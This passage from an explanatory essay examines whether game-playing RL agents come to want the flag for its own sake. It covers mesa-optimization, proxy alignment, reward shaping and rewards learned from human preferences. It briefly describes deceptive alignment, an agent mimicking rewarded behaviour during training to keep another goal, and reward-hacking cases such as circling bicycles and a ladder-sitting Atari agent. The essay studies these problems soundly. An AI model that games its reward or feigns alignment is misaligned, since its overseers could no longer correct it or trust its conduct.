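To see which habits the agents formed, the researchers divided matches into pieces two seconds long and described each moment by 56 facts, such as who had the flag and which players were nearby. A second neural network compressed these descriptions, and a statistical method sorted the pieces into 32 groups of similar behaviour. Three of the groups had a particularly clear history:

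| Behaviour | When it was common |
|---|---|
| Waiting in the opponents' base | From early in training |
| Following a teammate | Midway through training, then rare |
| Defending the home base | Most prominent late in training |

Waiting in the opponents' base comes closest to evidence of an aim. The agent stays where there is currently no flag until one reappears, which the simple rule "flag in view, go forward" would not produce. The agent seems to expect the flag to come back, but a slightly longer list of rules could produce the same behaviour if one of them told it to stay when the enemy base has no flag. Jaderberg and colleagues saw the behaviour only in agents whose network had both a fast and a slow part, which they designed to help with memory and with keeping to a course of action. This makes it more plausible that the agents expect the flag to return, but doesn't establish that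 they do.

Following a teammate is the behaviour most relevant to keeping that teammate in play. The preprint describes following a teammate who carried the flag as a habit that the agents "discovered and discarded midway through training". According to the 2019 account, the agents dropped the habit because they learned to cooperate in a more complementary manner. Two players who split up can presumably do more than two who run the same route, at least once each can reliably bring a flag home alone.

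The agents stopped following their teammates as training continued, which suggests that the habit was worth less to a skilful team than to a middling one. This change does not show that the agents had valued a teammate only instrumentally. The habit disappeared because further training changed their policies over many thousands of matches, not because the agents noticed during a match that it had stopped helping. Training can remove a terminal goal as well as an instrumental one if the behaviour that goal produces earns less reward.

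It is also unclear whether the agents followed their teammates to protect them. A follower is in a good position to tag opponents who chase the flag carrier, and it earns a reward for each tag. If the opponents tag the carrier, the follower can earn another reward by picking up the dropped flag. It may also earn a reward when its teammate captures the flag. An agent could learn to follow from these rewards even if its teammate's safety did not affect its choices.

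Late in training, the agents defended their base more, and the penalty for opposing captures also increased. This is some evidence that changes in the reward weights affected behaviour. But the agents' skill, opponents and training settings were changing at the same time, so the correlation doesn't establish that the higher penalty caused the increase in defence.

### What the agents did without opponents

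The researchers also put trained agents into a version of the game called fetch, which has two teammates and no opponents. The agents had not trained on it. Each type of agent played 10,000 matches on unfamiliar indoor maps, and the average number of flags scored per match was as follows:

| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Scripted bot supplied with the game | 14 |
| Self-play, Quake's points | 9 |
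| Population-based training, Quake's points | 14 |
| Main agent without the slow part of the network | 23 |
| Main agent | 37 |
| Agent without the slow part, trained on fetch | 30 |
| Agent with the slow part, trained on fetch | 44 |

The main agent scored 37 flags in five minutes, 84 per cent of what the same design achieved when DeepMind trained it only for fetch, with a reward for pick-ups and captures. So the main agent could find flags and bring them home without opponents around. Jaderberg and colleagues describe the test as a measure of how well agents cooperate while finding their way, and report that the main agent, unlike the simpler versions, had learned to coordinate its movements with its teammate.

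The test also gives evidence about what the agents were aiming at, although DeepMind designed it for a different purpose. With no opponents, one capture is enough to win. An agent that pursued flags only to win, and had detected that it and its teammate were alone, would have no reason to fetch a second one. The main agent fetched dozens, as one would expect of an agent whose training rewarded every capture, no matter how far ahead its team was.

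But there are other explanations. An agent sees only what is in front of it, so it couldn't be sure that no opponents would appear, and in training extra captures had always been a sensible way to guard against a comeback. A fixed habit of running between the bases would also produce the same score. And since captures were possible throughout, the test can't distinguish an aim of holding the flag from an aim of scoring with it. That would require a match in which agents can pick up the flag but can't score with it.

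Fetch could also have shown whether agents escort teammates when doing so serves no purpose. It has no opponents to tag anyone, so an agent that kept escorting its teammate would have been acting either out of habit or on a terminal goal. The published results for fetch include flag counts and maps of where the agents went, but not how often one agent escorted the other.

### How OpenAI Five rewarded survival

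OpenAI Five, another team of game-playing agents from the same period, did get a direct reward for keeping its members alive. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes this team, which OpenAI trained to play Dota 2. In the game, two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's base. A hero that dies has to wait before returning to play, much like a tagged player in Capture the Flag. In 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions.

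Its designers wrote the reward by hand, using their knowledge of the game. Winning was worth 5 points, and the heroes also received rewards for intermediate gains such as gold and experience. A hero lost 1 point each time it died.

The designers also decided how far the heroes should share their rewards. They set this with a number between 0 and 1 that they called team spirit, written τ here. If ρᵢ is what hero i earned individually and ρ̄ is the average over all five heroes, the hero received

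rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

With team spirit (τ) at 0, each hero's reward would depend only on its own points. With τ at 1, all five heroes receive the same reward. When one hero dies, the team's average falls by 0.2. At a team spirit of 0.3, the hero that died loses 0.76 points and each teammate loses 0.06. At a team spirit of 1, all five lose 0.2, so a hero loses as much when a teammate dies as when it dies itself. The team loses 1 point in total at either setting.

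The designers ultimately wanted heroes to share rewards fully, since a team should act for its common success. But when a hero shares in the rewards for everything its teammates do, its own reward contains a lot of noise from actions it had no part in, which makes basic skills harder to learn. So the designers began with less sharing and increased it during training.

OpenAI Five's training rewarded a hero directly for a teammate's survival, in addition to any help this gave towards winning. DeepMind's agents had no such reward, so if one had protected its teammate at some cost to its own tags and captures, it would have had to learn the teammate's worth from the events that followed. Their training did reward them for picking up the flag as well as for what that led to, just as OpenAI's heroes were rewarded for survival as well as for winning.

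## Why might an agent come to want the flag for its own sake?

DeepMind's agents got a reward whenever they picked up the flag, so it would not be very surprising if they valued flags for their own sake. An agent rewarded only for winning is a more puzzling case. It has good reason to fetch the flag as a means to winning. Several writers argue that training can turn such a means into an end, while others reply that enough training or intelligence would prevent this.

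These arguments mostly concern agents that choose what to do partly by predicting where it will lead, rather than agents made only of reflexes.

### Losing track of the reason

Suppose an agent starts out wanting only to win. It reasons that winning requires captures and that captures require the flag, so it goes for the flag. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, calls this reasoning backchaining and describes how it might disappear. Because backchaining uses computation and occasionally interferes with the task, training might gradually reduce it until it almost never happens. The agent would then want the flag for its own sake, making the subgoal a terminal goal. Kokotajlo is writing about Agent-3, an imagined AI system in the scenario *AI 2027*, and about subgoals such as acquiring information and accumulating resources. But an agent trained to capture flags could save computation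 in the same way, because if it makes fifteen decisions a second, its reasoning will nearly always reach the same conclusion as the last time.

This shows that an agent may stop thinking about why it wants the flag, but that isn't quite the same as wanting it terminally. A commuter who catches the 7.40 every morning doesn't think about their salary on the platform, but they stop catching the train when they leave the job. The difference depends on whether the agent can still return to its reason when circumstances change. If the flag is useful in every training match, the agent never needs to return to the reason, and training does nothing to maintain the ability. Kokotajlo allows that this ability may be only partly lost, with the subgoal becoming terminal in a widening set of circumstances. An agent might chase flags unthinkingly for most of a match and still consider the score in the last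 few seconds.

### The analogy with evolution

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) compares training to natural selection. Roughly, natural selection favours organisms that pass on more copies of their genes, including through relatives. Yet few people care how common their genes are. They care about food, company, sex and avoiding pain, which helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and some decide not to have children.

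Hubinger and colleagues also explain why this might have been the better design. They imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to realise that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which is much harder than disliking pain.

The analogy shows that a process that selects for one thing can produce planners that want something else. It doesn't show how often this happens, and Hubinger and colleagues don't expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny. Evolution shapes the brain indirectly, through DNA, while a learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights directly. Early humans also had no way of finding out about genes, so to make them want genetic fitness, evolution would have had to build in a model of genes. A flag agent can see flags and captures, and could keep count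 of the score. Evolution's failure to make people want genetic fitness is therefore weak evidence that training would fail to make an agent want to win.

Kokotajlo also compares training to learning within one lifetime, in which the brain's reward system strengthens some connections and weakens others. People come to value their reputation, their career or honesty, presumably because pursuing them coincided with reward. This seems a closer parallel for a policy than evolution, which corresponds to the upper level of training in DeepMind's study. That level selected reward weights that helped agents win, much as evolution gave people a liking for food. What the policy learned from those rewards corresponds to what a person comes to value over a lifetime.

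### Proxy alignment

Hubinger and colleagues call a learned system a mesa-optimizer if it searches among possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call this internal objective the mesa-objective. The base objective is the one that training optimises, which in the flag example is winning. A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in every situation it might meet later. One form of pseudo-alignment is proxy alignment, in which the system pursues a proxy for the base objective.

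"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses a cleaning robot to illustrate two special cases of proxy alignment. A robot that wants to sweep dusty floors as often as possible is side-effect aligned, because sweeping makes the floor clean whether or not the robot cares about cleanliness. It would scatter the dust so that it could sweep again. A robot that wants dust in its vacuum cleaner is instrumentally aligned, because it cleans the floor as a means of getting dust. It would stop cleaning the floor if it found a potted plant with plenty of soil to vacuum up.

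An agent that wants to carry flags home is side-effect aligned, since it wins matches as a side effect of doing what it wants. An instrumentally aligned agent uses the base objective as a means to what it wants. The term "instrumental alignment" is easy to misapply to the flag because it sounds like it describes an agent that has turned an instrument into an end.

Other ways of wanting the flag fall under different headings:

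| What the agent wants | Why it wins in training | Type of alignment | When it would stop trying to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| To carry flags home | Flags carried home become captures | Side-effect | When defending matters more than fetching |
| To pick up flags as often as possible | A capture puts the flag back where the agent can pick it up again | General proxy | When it can drop a flag and pick it up on the spot |
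| To keep the flag for ever | It wrongly believes that it still has the flag after a capture | Suboptimality | When it discovers its mistake |
| To receive the reward signal | Winning produces the signal | Instrumental | When it can produce the signal in some other way |

In the general case of proxy alignment, some third factor increases both what the agent wants and the base objective. In the second row, that factor is capturing the flag, which leads to both wins and more pick-ups. In suboptimality alignment, shown in the third row, the agent does well in training because of a flaw in its reasoning. Without its mistaken belief, an agent that wanted to keep the flag would never bring it in, and training would soon change the agent.

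The table also shows that an unintended goal can be upstream of a win, like carrying a flag home, which helps cause the win, or downstream of it, like the reward signal, which the win causes. The agent goes wrong when it pursues an upstream goal that no longer produces a win, or a downstream goal that it can reach without winning.

Training may fail to distinguish between goals that lead to the same behavior. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that wants to press the button behaves exactly like one that wants the light. The timing of the reward shows that it depends on the light, but this doesn't help if training selects agents only by what they do. Similarly, capturing the flag comes some seconds after picking it up, and a good critic would learn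 which of them brings the reward. But if two policies always act alike, they get the same reward, whatever their goals.

Training can't distinguish the right goal from many others, so good results in training don't show which of these goals an agent has. Hubinger and colleagues infer from the number of such goals that most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned. The number alone doesn't support this, because a learning algorithm doesn't draw goals at random, and a single simple goal could be more likely than a thousand contrived ones put together.

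### Why a limited agent may do better with a proxy

Wanting a proxy sometimes helps an agent get the final reward. As an invented example, suppose a flag is five seconds' run from an agent's base, so the round trip takes ten seconds. The agent can plan only five seconds ahead and ignores everything later. If it values only captures, every plan it can make at its base is worth zero, so it wanders. It stumbles on the flag in 10 per cent of rounds. From there it can foresee a capture, and it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so it scores in 8 per cent of all rounds.

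Now suppose that the agent also values picking up the flag. It can foresee a pick-up while still at its own base, so it heads straight for the flag and gets it in 60 per cent of rounds. It brings the flag home 80 per cent of the time, as before, and so scores in 48 per cent of rounds. Even a designer who cared only about captures would therefore do well to make this agent value picking up the flag.

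An agent that could plan ten seconds ahead would foresee the capture from the start and score just as often without valuing the pick-up. Valuing it would be at best harmless, and might draw the agent away from its base when it should be defending. So the best internal reward for an agent depends on what it can work out for itself, and can differ from what the designer wants. DeepMind's discount also made its agents short-sighted, though it reduced the weight of later rewards gradually instead of cutting them off at a fixed point. This is one reason frequent rewards helped them.

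In this example, the designer supplies the proxy. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the learning algorithm could also supply one, which they call pre-computation. Training works out in advance which proxies lead to the base objective, so the agent can use its computation to make better plans instead of reasoning about what matters. This requires a fairly stable connection between the proxy and the base objective. The benefit should be greater in complicated environments, where there is more to work out and more proxies to choose from, and when the training process favours agents that compute quickly.

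The argument seems sound, but it only explains why an agent would store the conclusion that flags are useful, which it can do without making the flag a terminal goal. A critic does something similar when it assigns a high value to having the flag. If the agent can revise this estimate when flags stop leading to captures, computing the flag's value in advance has only saved it some time.

### What reward strengthens

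In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". For instance, rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens the computations that recognise trash, seek it out and put it away. Turner thinks it is usually a mistake to treat a reward function as a description of what the trained agent will want, and concludes that agents trained this way will not come to value mainly the reward signal itself.

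Shard theory, a related view, describes an agent's values as a collection of shards, which are influences on its decisions that particular situations activate. A flag shard would become active when the agent had a chance of getting the flag, and would push it towards plans for getting it. Rewards for winning could build such a shard if flag-seeking computations were regularly active before wins. The agent might also have a shard for guarding its base and another for following its teammate, with no single overarching goal.

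This is broadly right about how learning works, but it leaves open which computations the reward strengthens. Suppose one agent fetches the flag because a flag shard is active, and another because it has worked out that it needs a capture to win. If both win, training strengthens whatever produced each agent's behavior, which in the second agent includes the aim of winning. So the argument leads to a terminal goal only if the agent was already seeking the flag without reasoning about the win.

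There is some reason to expect an agent to want the flag for its own sake early in training. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a learning algorithm makes small changes, each of which has to help given what the network can already do. An agent can benefit from learning to get the flag before it understands how the flag leads to a win, but that understanding is of little use until it can get the flag. They therefore expect agents to become good at pursuing proxies first and possibly to become better aligned later. They acknowledge that this argument is informal.

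Even if the agent later comes to want to win, it might keep its earlier aim because that aim does no harm in the matches it plays.

### Could a capable agent do without the proxy?

A good planner doesn't need to value the flag for its own sake to fetch it, just as people buy train tickets without valuing the tickets themselves. If an agent wants to win and understands the game, it can work out whether it needs the flag on any given map.

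This reply shows that a capable agent doesn't need a terminal goal, but not that it won't have one. People are good planners, and they still want things for their own sake that evolution favoured only as means. An agent could also acquire its goals before it learned to plan well. Later training would then improve its planning, which it might use to pursue the goals it already had.

Online forums have debated this question in terms of "wrapper-minds", agents whose whole problem-solving ability serves one fixed goal. The debate began with *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, in which nostalgebraist (2022) argues that highly capable agents need not have this structure. In this view, human abilities are general tools that people can apply to many subgoals without serving one fixed goal.

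A reply, *In defense of wrapper minds*, argues that varied training pushes an agent towards pursuing whatever the training rewards. Any other goal will sooner or later reduce its reward, and the learning algorithm then weakens that goal in proportion to the loss. If the environment is too varied for the agent to memorise what to do, it must also learn to produce new strategies as it goes along, and the reply argues that training will build this ability only if it serves the reward. So an agent that regularly faced matches in which fetching flags was a mistake would have to learn more than "fetch flags".

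Commenters raised several objections. If an agent pursues something else after a lot of varied training, a defender can always say that the training wasn't varied enough, which makes the claim true by definition. A clever agent with a different goal could also work out what is rewarded in training and do that as long as necessary, so training wouldn't change its goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. And as an agent learns more during training about what earns reward, it may update its beliefs about the world without changing its goals.

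By the end, the two sides disagreed less than the titles of the posts suggest. The defender agreed that the agent might still end up with a proxy, but expected the proxy to get closer to the rewarded goal as training became more varied. One critic doubted this, and added that even if it worked in principle, it might take a trillion episodes.

The objection about clever agents hardly applies to the flag game. To play along with training, an agent would have to know that it was in training and that its behaviour now would affect its goals later. Nothing in DeepMind's study suggests that its agents represented either fact. The objection matters more for systems such as Kokotajlo's Agent-3, which by assumption knows a great deal about its own situation.

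*What is inner alignment?* takes a more practical approach, which is to retrain an agent that has learned the wrong goal. Developers can do this if they have a reward they trust in the new situation. They would need to notice that the situation had changed and, where mistakes are serious, keep the agent out of unsafe states in the meantime. This is easy enough for a game agent, which can lose some matches after a rule change makes flags useless and learn from them. But developers can correct only the failures they detect, and the agent may still want flags in situations that the new training doesn't cover.

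### Could the agent want the reward itself?

The agent might instead come to want reward, and treat both flags and wins as ways of getting it. The main argument, as Kokotajlo presents it, is that an agent with any other goal will sometimes miss out on reward during training, so training will push it towards caring about reward. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that Gwern, a writer on AI, similarly argued, against Turner, that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward.

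Kokotajlo also gives several counterarguments. The agent may never face a training situation in which its goal conflicts with reward, or may face one too rarely to matter. Most people aren't devoted to their reward circuitry, although some people with drug addictions may come close. Even if reward is the best goal to have in training, the agent may act outside training on a simpler goal that predicted reward during training.

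The answer depends partly on how the agent works. A planner like PlaNet chooses actions by their predicted reward, so it aims at its own estimate of reward by design. Hubinger and colleagues see an advantage in this, because developers can train the estimate directly for accuracy instead of selecting it only for the behaviour it produces. The estimate can still be wrong in unfamiliar situations. An agent built like DeepMind's can act without predicting reward, so Turner's account fits it better. However, its network receives its last reward as an input and could represent it.

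If an agent rewarded only for winning did come to want reward, it would value the flag instrumentally, as its designers intended. Its ultimate goal would still be unintended, but it would act like an agent that wants to win unless it could get the reward without winning, which isn't possible in an ordinary match.

### What decides between the views

Whether an agent comes to want the flag for its own sake depends largely on how often the proxy and the final reward favour different actions in training. Suppose that fetching the flag is a mistake in 1 match in 100, and that it lowers the chance of winning those matches from 65 to 35 per cent. An agent that always wants the flag then wins 0.3 percentage points less often overall than one that wants to win. An observer who saw only match results would need about 220,000 matches from each agent to be reasonably sure of this difference, meaning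 that it is twice its standard error. If the observer knew in which matches fetching the flag was a mistake, about 20 of those from each agent would be enough, and each agent would need to play only about 2,000 matches to produce them.

The figures suggest why a good critic matters, although a learning algorithm doesn't compare two finished agents like this. A critic that can distinguish situations in which fetching the flag is a mistake from ordinary ones can attribute the loss to that decision. If it can't, the signal is mostly noise.

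How the training varies also matters. DeepMind's agents played on many maps, which kept them from relying on any one map's layout. But they needed the flag to score on every map, so the variety did little to separate wanting the flag from wanting to win. A few matches in which a team should leave the flag alone could be more informative than a large number of new maps.

When training does penalise the proxy, the agent may learn an exception instead of a new goal. For example, it might fetch flags except when its team is ahead with little time left. Kokotajlo calls this an if-else compromise, and contrasts it with a weighted compromise, in which the agent balances two goals everywhere. He and two colleagues each gave at least an 80 per cent chance that if-else compromises would feature prominently in Agent-3's goals. Their estimates were 50, 80 and 50 per cent for proxies and broadly useful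 subgoals, and 50, 5 and 20 per cent for reward. Several kinds of goal can feature at once, so the figures don't have to add up to 100. These are guesses about an imagined system, and they differ enough to show that the arguments leave much unsettled.

The further ahead an agent can see, the less it gains from a proxy, as the invented example showed, but a more capable agent also pursues a wrong goal more competently. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* discusses the fear, which it associates with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that today's methods will give AI systems a messy mix of strange drives that become catastrophic in very powerful systems. The essay treats this as a serious concern, but a less worrying one than they do, especially for systems of intermediate capability.

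Finally, training tends to favour goals that are simpler for the network to represent. Hubinger and colleagues expect some proxies to be simpler than the intended goal, particularly when they are closely tied to what the agent observes. The flag is one such proxy, since it is visible in the game and its status is on the agent's screen. An agent that wants to win has to represent both teams' scores and, to act sensibly near the end, the time left. But simplicity for a network is hard to judge from outside. Kokotajlo calls predicting which goals are easy to learn more an art than a science, and notes that the intended goal is also among those that would do well in training.

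An agent could also come to want something between holding the flag and winning the match, such as captures. Such an agent would need to represent the flag and its own base, but not the score or the clock. It would handle most situations better than an agent that wanted only to hold the flag, because it would carry the flag to its base and wouldn't want a flag it couldn't score with. In an ordinary match, it would rarely do worse than an agent that wanted to win. Training on match results could therefore make captures a terminal goal while leaving the flag as a means to them.

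## What goes wrong when a means is rewarded as an end?

An agent may come to pursue the flag for its own sake even if its reward depends only on winning. A designer can also build this mistake into the reward, by rewarding the agent for something that matters only as a means. If only captures score, holding the flag earns no reward, but it has a high value because it can lead to captures. A designer who rewards the agent for holding the flag is treating some of that value as reward.

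A means is easily mistaken for an end because people's choices usually reflect both. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her choice alone doesn't show whether she prefers the taste of vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. In the second case, a helpful assistant would look for healthier ice cream. Similarly, someone who gives a high rating to a player holding the flag is probably thinking of the capture to come.

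Developers also reward means deliberately, because an agent learns faster from frequent rewards. This is called reward shaping. Some forms of it are safe.

### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a certain kind of bonus never changes which policy is best. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, which assigns a number to each state. When the agent goes from state s to state s′, it receives its usual reward plus

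F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent therefore gains when the potential rises and pays when it falls.

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted bonuses over a match. The first contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contains −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel, and the same happens at every later step. Only the two ends remain. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows, a return of G over T steps becomes

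G′ = G + γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

The agent's policy does not affect the starting state, so if the potential is zero at the end, the bonus shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) also gives this result. The bonus therefore preserves the ranking of all policies.

Let Φ be 1 while the agent holds the flag and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the agent gets a bonus of 1 for picking up the flag, 0 for carrying it, and −1 for losing it, so the bonuses add up to zero if an opponent tags the agent. A capture also ends the agent's hold on the flag, so the agent gets −1 then too, and only the reward for the capture remains. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus is 0.99 for the pick-up, −0.01 for each further step of carrying, and −1 for losing the flag. The discounted sum of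 the bonuses is still zero, however long the agent carries the flag.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the potential must be zero in all terminal states, which here include the end of the match. If the agent could keep its bonus by holding the flag at the final whistle, it might grab the flag in the last seconds when it should be defending. The training program therefore has to subtract 1 from the agent's reward if it is holding the flag when the match ends.

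Designers could treat the teammate the same way, subtracting 1 from the agent's reward when opponents tag the teammate and adding 1 when the teammate returns. The agent would get immediate feedback about its teammate, but the best policy wouldn't guard the teammate any more than before.

According to *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019), the potential form is necessary as well as sufficient for the guarantee. Any other bonus would change the best policy in at least one environment, though it may be harmless in others, so a designer who uses one has to know enough about the particular game to rule out such a change there.

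The theorem is about which policy is best, and an agent may not reach that policy in the training it gets. It also doesn't establish which goals the agent acquires, since even a safe bonus for pick-ups could strengthen flag-seeking early in training. Bahrpeyma (2026) adds in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the original guarantee assumes a fixed potential, though later work extends it to some that change over time, and that practice often departs from the theory. For instance, a program that replaced all negative rewards with zero would remove the penalty for losing the flag.

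### The pick-up cycle

Under Quake's default points, the agent earns 1 for picking up the flag and loses nothing when an opponent tags it. So it can pick up the flag, get tagged, come back and pick it up again, earning 1 each time without ever scoring.

In a 1998 experiment that Bahrpeyma credits with motivating the theorem, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting reward for progress on each lap. With a potential-based bonus and no discounting, a full circle would have earned no net bonus, because it starts and ends at the same potential.

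The agent probably has less incentive to repeat the pick-up cycle than the bicycle agent had to ride in circles. A run that ends in a capture earns 7 points, 1 for the pick-up and 6 for the capture, so a cycle that earns 1 point is better only if it takes less than a seventh of the time. If a full run takes 20 seconds, the agent would have to get tagged, respawn and reach the flag again in under three seconds.

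The points are more misleading when captures are unlikely. If only one run in twenty succeeds, each run still earns 1.3 points on average, 1 of them for picking up the flag, so the agent may keep running when defending the base would help its team more. Even so, the agents DeepMind trained on Quake's points did learn to capture flags.

DeepMind's main agents received penalties when opponents tagged them while they carried the flag and when opponents returned it, but the starting weights on rewards and penalties were random. If Jaderberg and colleagues drew each weight separately, fewer than a third of the agents would have started with a reward for pick-ups larger than the two penalties combined. Those agents would at first have gained reward overall by picking up the flag, being tagged and having the flag returned, although selection for winning could later correct the weights.

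### How a small reward can ruin the best policy

To earn the pick-up bonus again, an agent first has to lose the flag. If the reward instead pays for every step spent holding the flag, the agent only has to keep it. Marklund and colleagues use an environment with three states to show how badly this can go:

| State | True reward | Result of "move" | Result of "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise no change | No change |
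| Instrumental goal | −1 | Terminal goal | No change |
| Terminal goal | M | Common state | Common state |

M is large and ε is small, so the agent usually waits a long time in the common state. The aim is to maximize the average reward per step over unlimited time, without discounting.

The best policy is always to move. The agent then spends 1/ε steps on average in the common state and one step in each of the others, so a round takes 1/ε + 2 steps and earns M − 1 points. If M is 20 and ε is 1/15, the agent earns 19 points every 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which loses 1 point per step.

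Now suppose that the designer gets one number wrong and gives the instrumental goal a reward of b, where b is positive. Staying there earns b per step, and moving earns b + M per round. Staying is better if

b > (b + M) / (1/ε + 2), which simplifies to b > M / (1/ε + 1)

An agent that stays at the instrumental goal gives up M, the reward for the terminal goal, once per round but gains b on each of the 1/ε + 1 steps that it would have spent elsewhere. If M is 20 and the average wait is 15 steps, staying is better when b exceeds 1.25. If the average wait is 100 steps, a b of 0.2 is enough, which is a hundredth of M. Above these thresholds, the agent that maximizes the designer's reward stays at the instrumental goal forever and gets the lowest possible true reward.

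Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result about rewards that mix in some value. They say that a reward conflates the two if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it equals

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Here β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation, and value counts future rewards relative to the long-run average. According to the theorem, for any fixed β above zero, the best policy under the mixed reward is the worst policy under the true one if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof, in the extended version by Marklund and colleagues (2025), shows that an M above 9/β² and an ε below β/3 are sufficient. For a β of 0.1, an M above 900 and an average wait of more than 30 steps are enough.

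Much smaller values of M can be enough. Working through the formulas for three cases gives the following thresholds:

| M | Average wait in the common state | Staying wins if β is above about |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 steps | 13 per cent |
| 20 | 100 steps | 6 per cent |
| 1,000 | 1,000 steps | 0.2 per cent |

This doesn't conflict with the theorem about potentials. A potential-based bonus rewards a rise in value, so an undiscounted agent gets nothing more by staying where it is, whereas the mixed reward includes the value itself at every step.

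### Would this happen in a flag game?

The result depends on two features of the environment. High-reward states must be hard to revisit, and the agent must be able to spend much of its time in a state with a high value but a reward well below average. If the agent could leave the common state in a single step, b would have to exceed half of M before staying became worthwhile, so a small error would do no harm. The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise in many environments that are more complex, but leave a general proof to future work.

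A flag game has both features to some degree. After a capture, the agent has to fetch the flag again before it can score. Holding the flag scores nothing, but the agent can keep doing it as long as it avoids opponents. Suppose a capture gives a reward of 6 and getting the flag back takes ten seconds, or 150 steps. Ignoring discounting, if the agent received a bonus of more than 6/150, or 0.04, for each step it held the flag, it would get more reward by never bringing the flag in. This threshold is less than 1 per cent of the reward for a capture.

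The consequences would be milder than in the three-state example, though. Opponents would hunt down an agent that kept their flag. Keeping it is also useful, because the other team can't score while its own flag is missing. A team that is one capture ahead can win by holding the flag until the end. Because a match lasts only five minutes, an agent that wanted both the bonus and the capture could carry the flag until the last few seconds and then bring it home.

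A bonus for each step the teammate is in play could do more damage, because both players could collect it by hiding in a corner, without scoring or defending.

Agents don't receive Quake's points or DeepMind's internal reward for each step they hold the flag or keep a teammate in play, so neither creates this incentive.

### Rewards learned from people's choices

Designers can avoid such bonuses when they write the reward themselves, but they often have a program learn the reward from people's preferences instead. People see pairs of short clips and choose the one they prefer. The program then fits a reward model, usually on the assumption that

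probability of choosing clip A = σ(total reward in A − total reward in B)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

Van Roy illustrates the problem with a robot that is rewarded only for reaching a treasure. By this formula, people should be indifferent between any two clips that start in the same place and end before the robot reaches the treasure. But they would probably prefer a clip in which the robot moves towards it. The program can explain this preference only by assigning reward to places near the treasure.

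Marklund and colleagues analyse what happens if people judge a clip by its reward plus the value of the state in which it ends. Suppose each pair of clips shows two different moves from the same starting state. The reward in the starting state is the same for both, so people choose according to the difference in value between the two end states. The program wrongly treats this as a difference in reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so β is 1. More comparisons of this kind wouldn't correct this error, because the result already assumes unlimited data.

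In the three-state environment, this learned reward produces the worst policy even if M is small. When ε is 1/15, an M of about 1.08 is enough. Longer clips would contain more actual reward, which should lower the share of value in the learned reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that severe misalignment would still follow, but their theorem requires the learned reward to be an exact weighted average of reward and value, which they acknowledge is unlikely for real reward models.

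Marklund and colleagues take their main empirical example from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video shows a high learned reward as the agent climbs, which fits the explanation well. But this is one game, and learned rewards can go wrong in other ways. In *Private Eye*, also in the study, the agent sometimes jumped towards a suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues attribute this to a reward for almost catching him, which they consider a separate error.

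They also imagine an AI therapist that treats patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients practise resisting a compulsion, at first for a minute and later for longer. If the learned reward increases with each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist gets more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

How much this applies to chatbots depends on how they are rewarded. As Bahrpeyma notes, a model learned from human comparisons may give a single score to a whole response. The chatbot then can't collect more reward by lingering at a promising point partway through. The danger seems greater for systems that are scored at each step of a task with many steps.

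### What designers can do about it

In their textbook, Sutton and Barto advise designers not to use the reward to teach an agent how to reach its goal. An agent trained only on match results would avoid the pick-up cycle, but DeepMind's agents learned nothing under that reward. As a compromise, DeepMind rewarded means but selected the reward weights for winning.

Designers can also reward changes in value. If they use the value function as the potential, the reward plus the bonus is the temporal-difference error, and its average for a given action is that action's advantage. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Knox and colleagues, which observes that using the optimal advantage as the reward leaves the best policies unchanged. But Knox and colleagues also found that agents did poorly in a set of episodic tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. This might happen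 in the flag game if the estimated gain from a pick-up is slightly larger than the estimated loss from being tagged, because the agent would again earn a little reward from each cycle.

Van Roy describes a method that he and Marklund proposed in 2024 for learning rewards from people's choices. The method assumes that these choices depend on both the reward in a clip and the value of its final state, and the program learns a separate function for each. It can then attribute a preference for holding the flag to value and train the agent on the reward alone. This could also help when people misunderstand the game. If they overrate the flag because strong teams tend to hold it, the error can end up in the value function rather than the reward function.

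The method needs some clips that differ in the rewards they contain, because comparisons of single moves from the same state can't separate reward from value directly, since the reward cancels out. Marklund and colleagues suspect that perfect separation may be too difficult, and their theorem implies that even a small remaining share of value could cause trouble in some environments.

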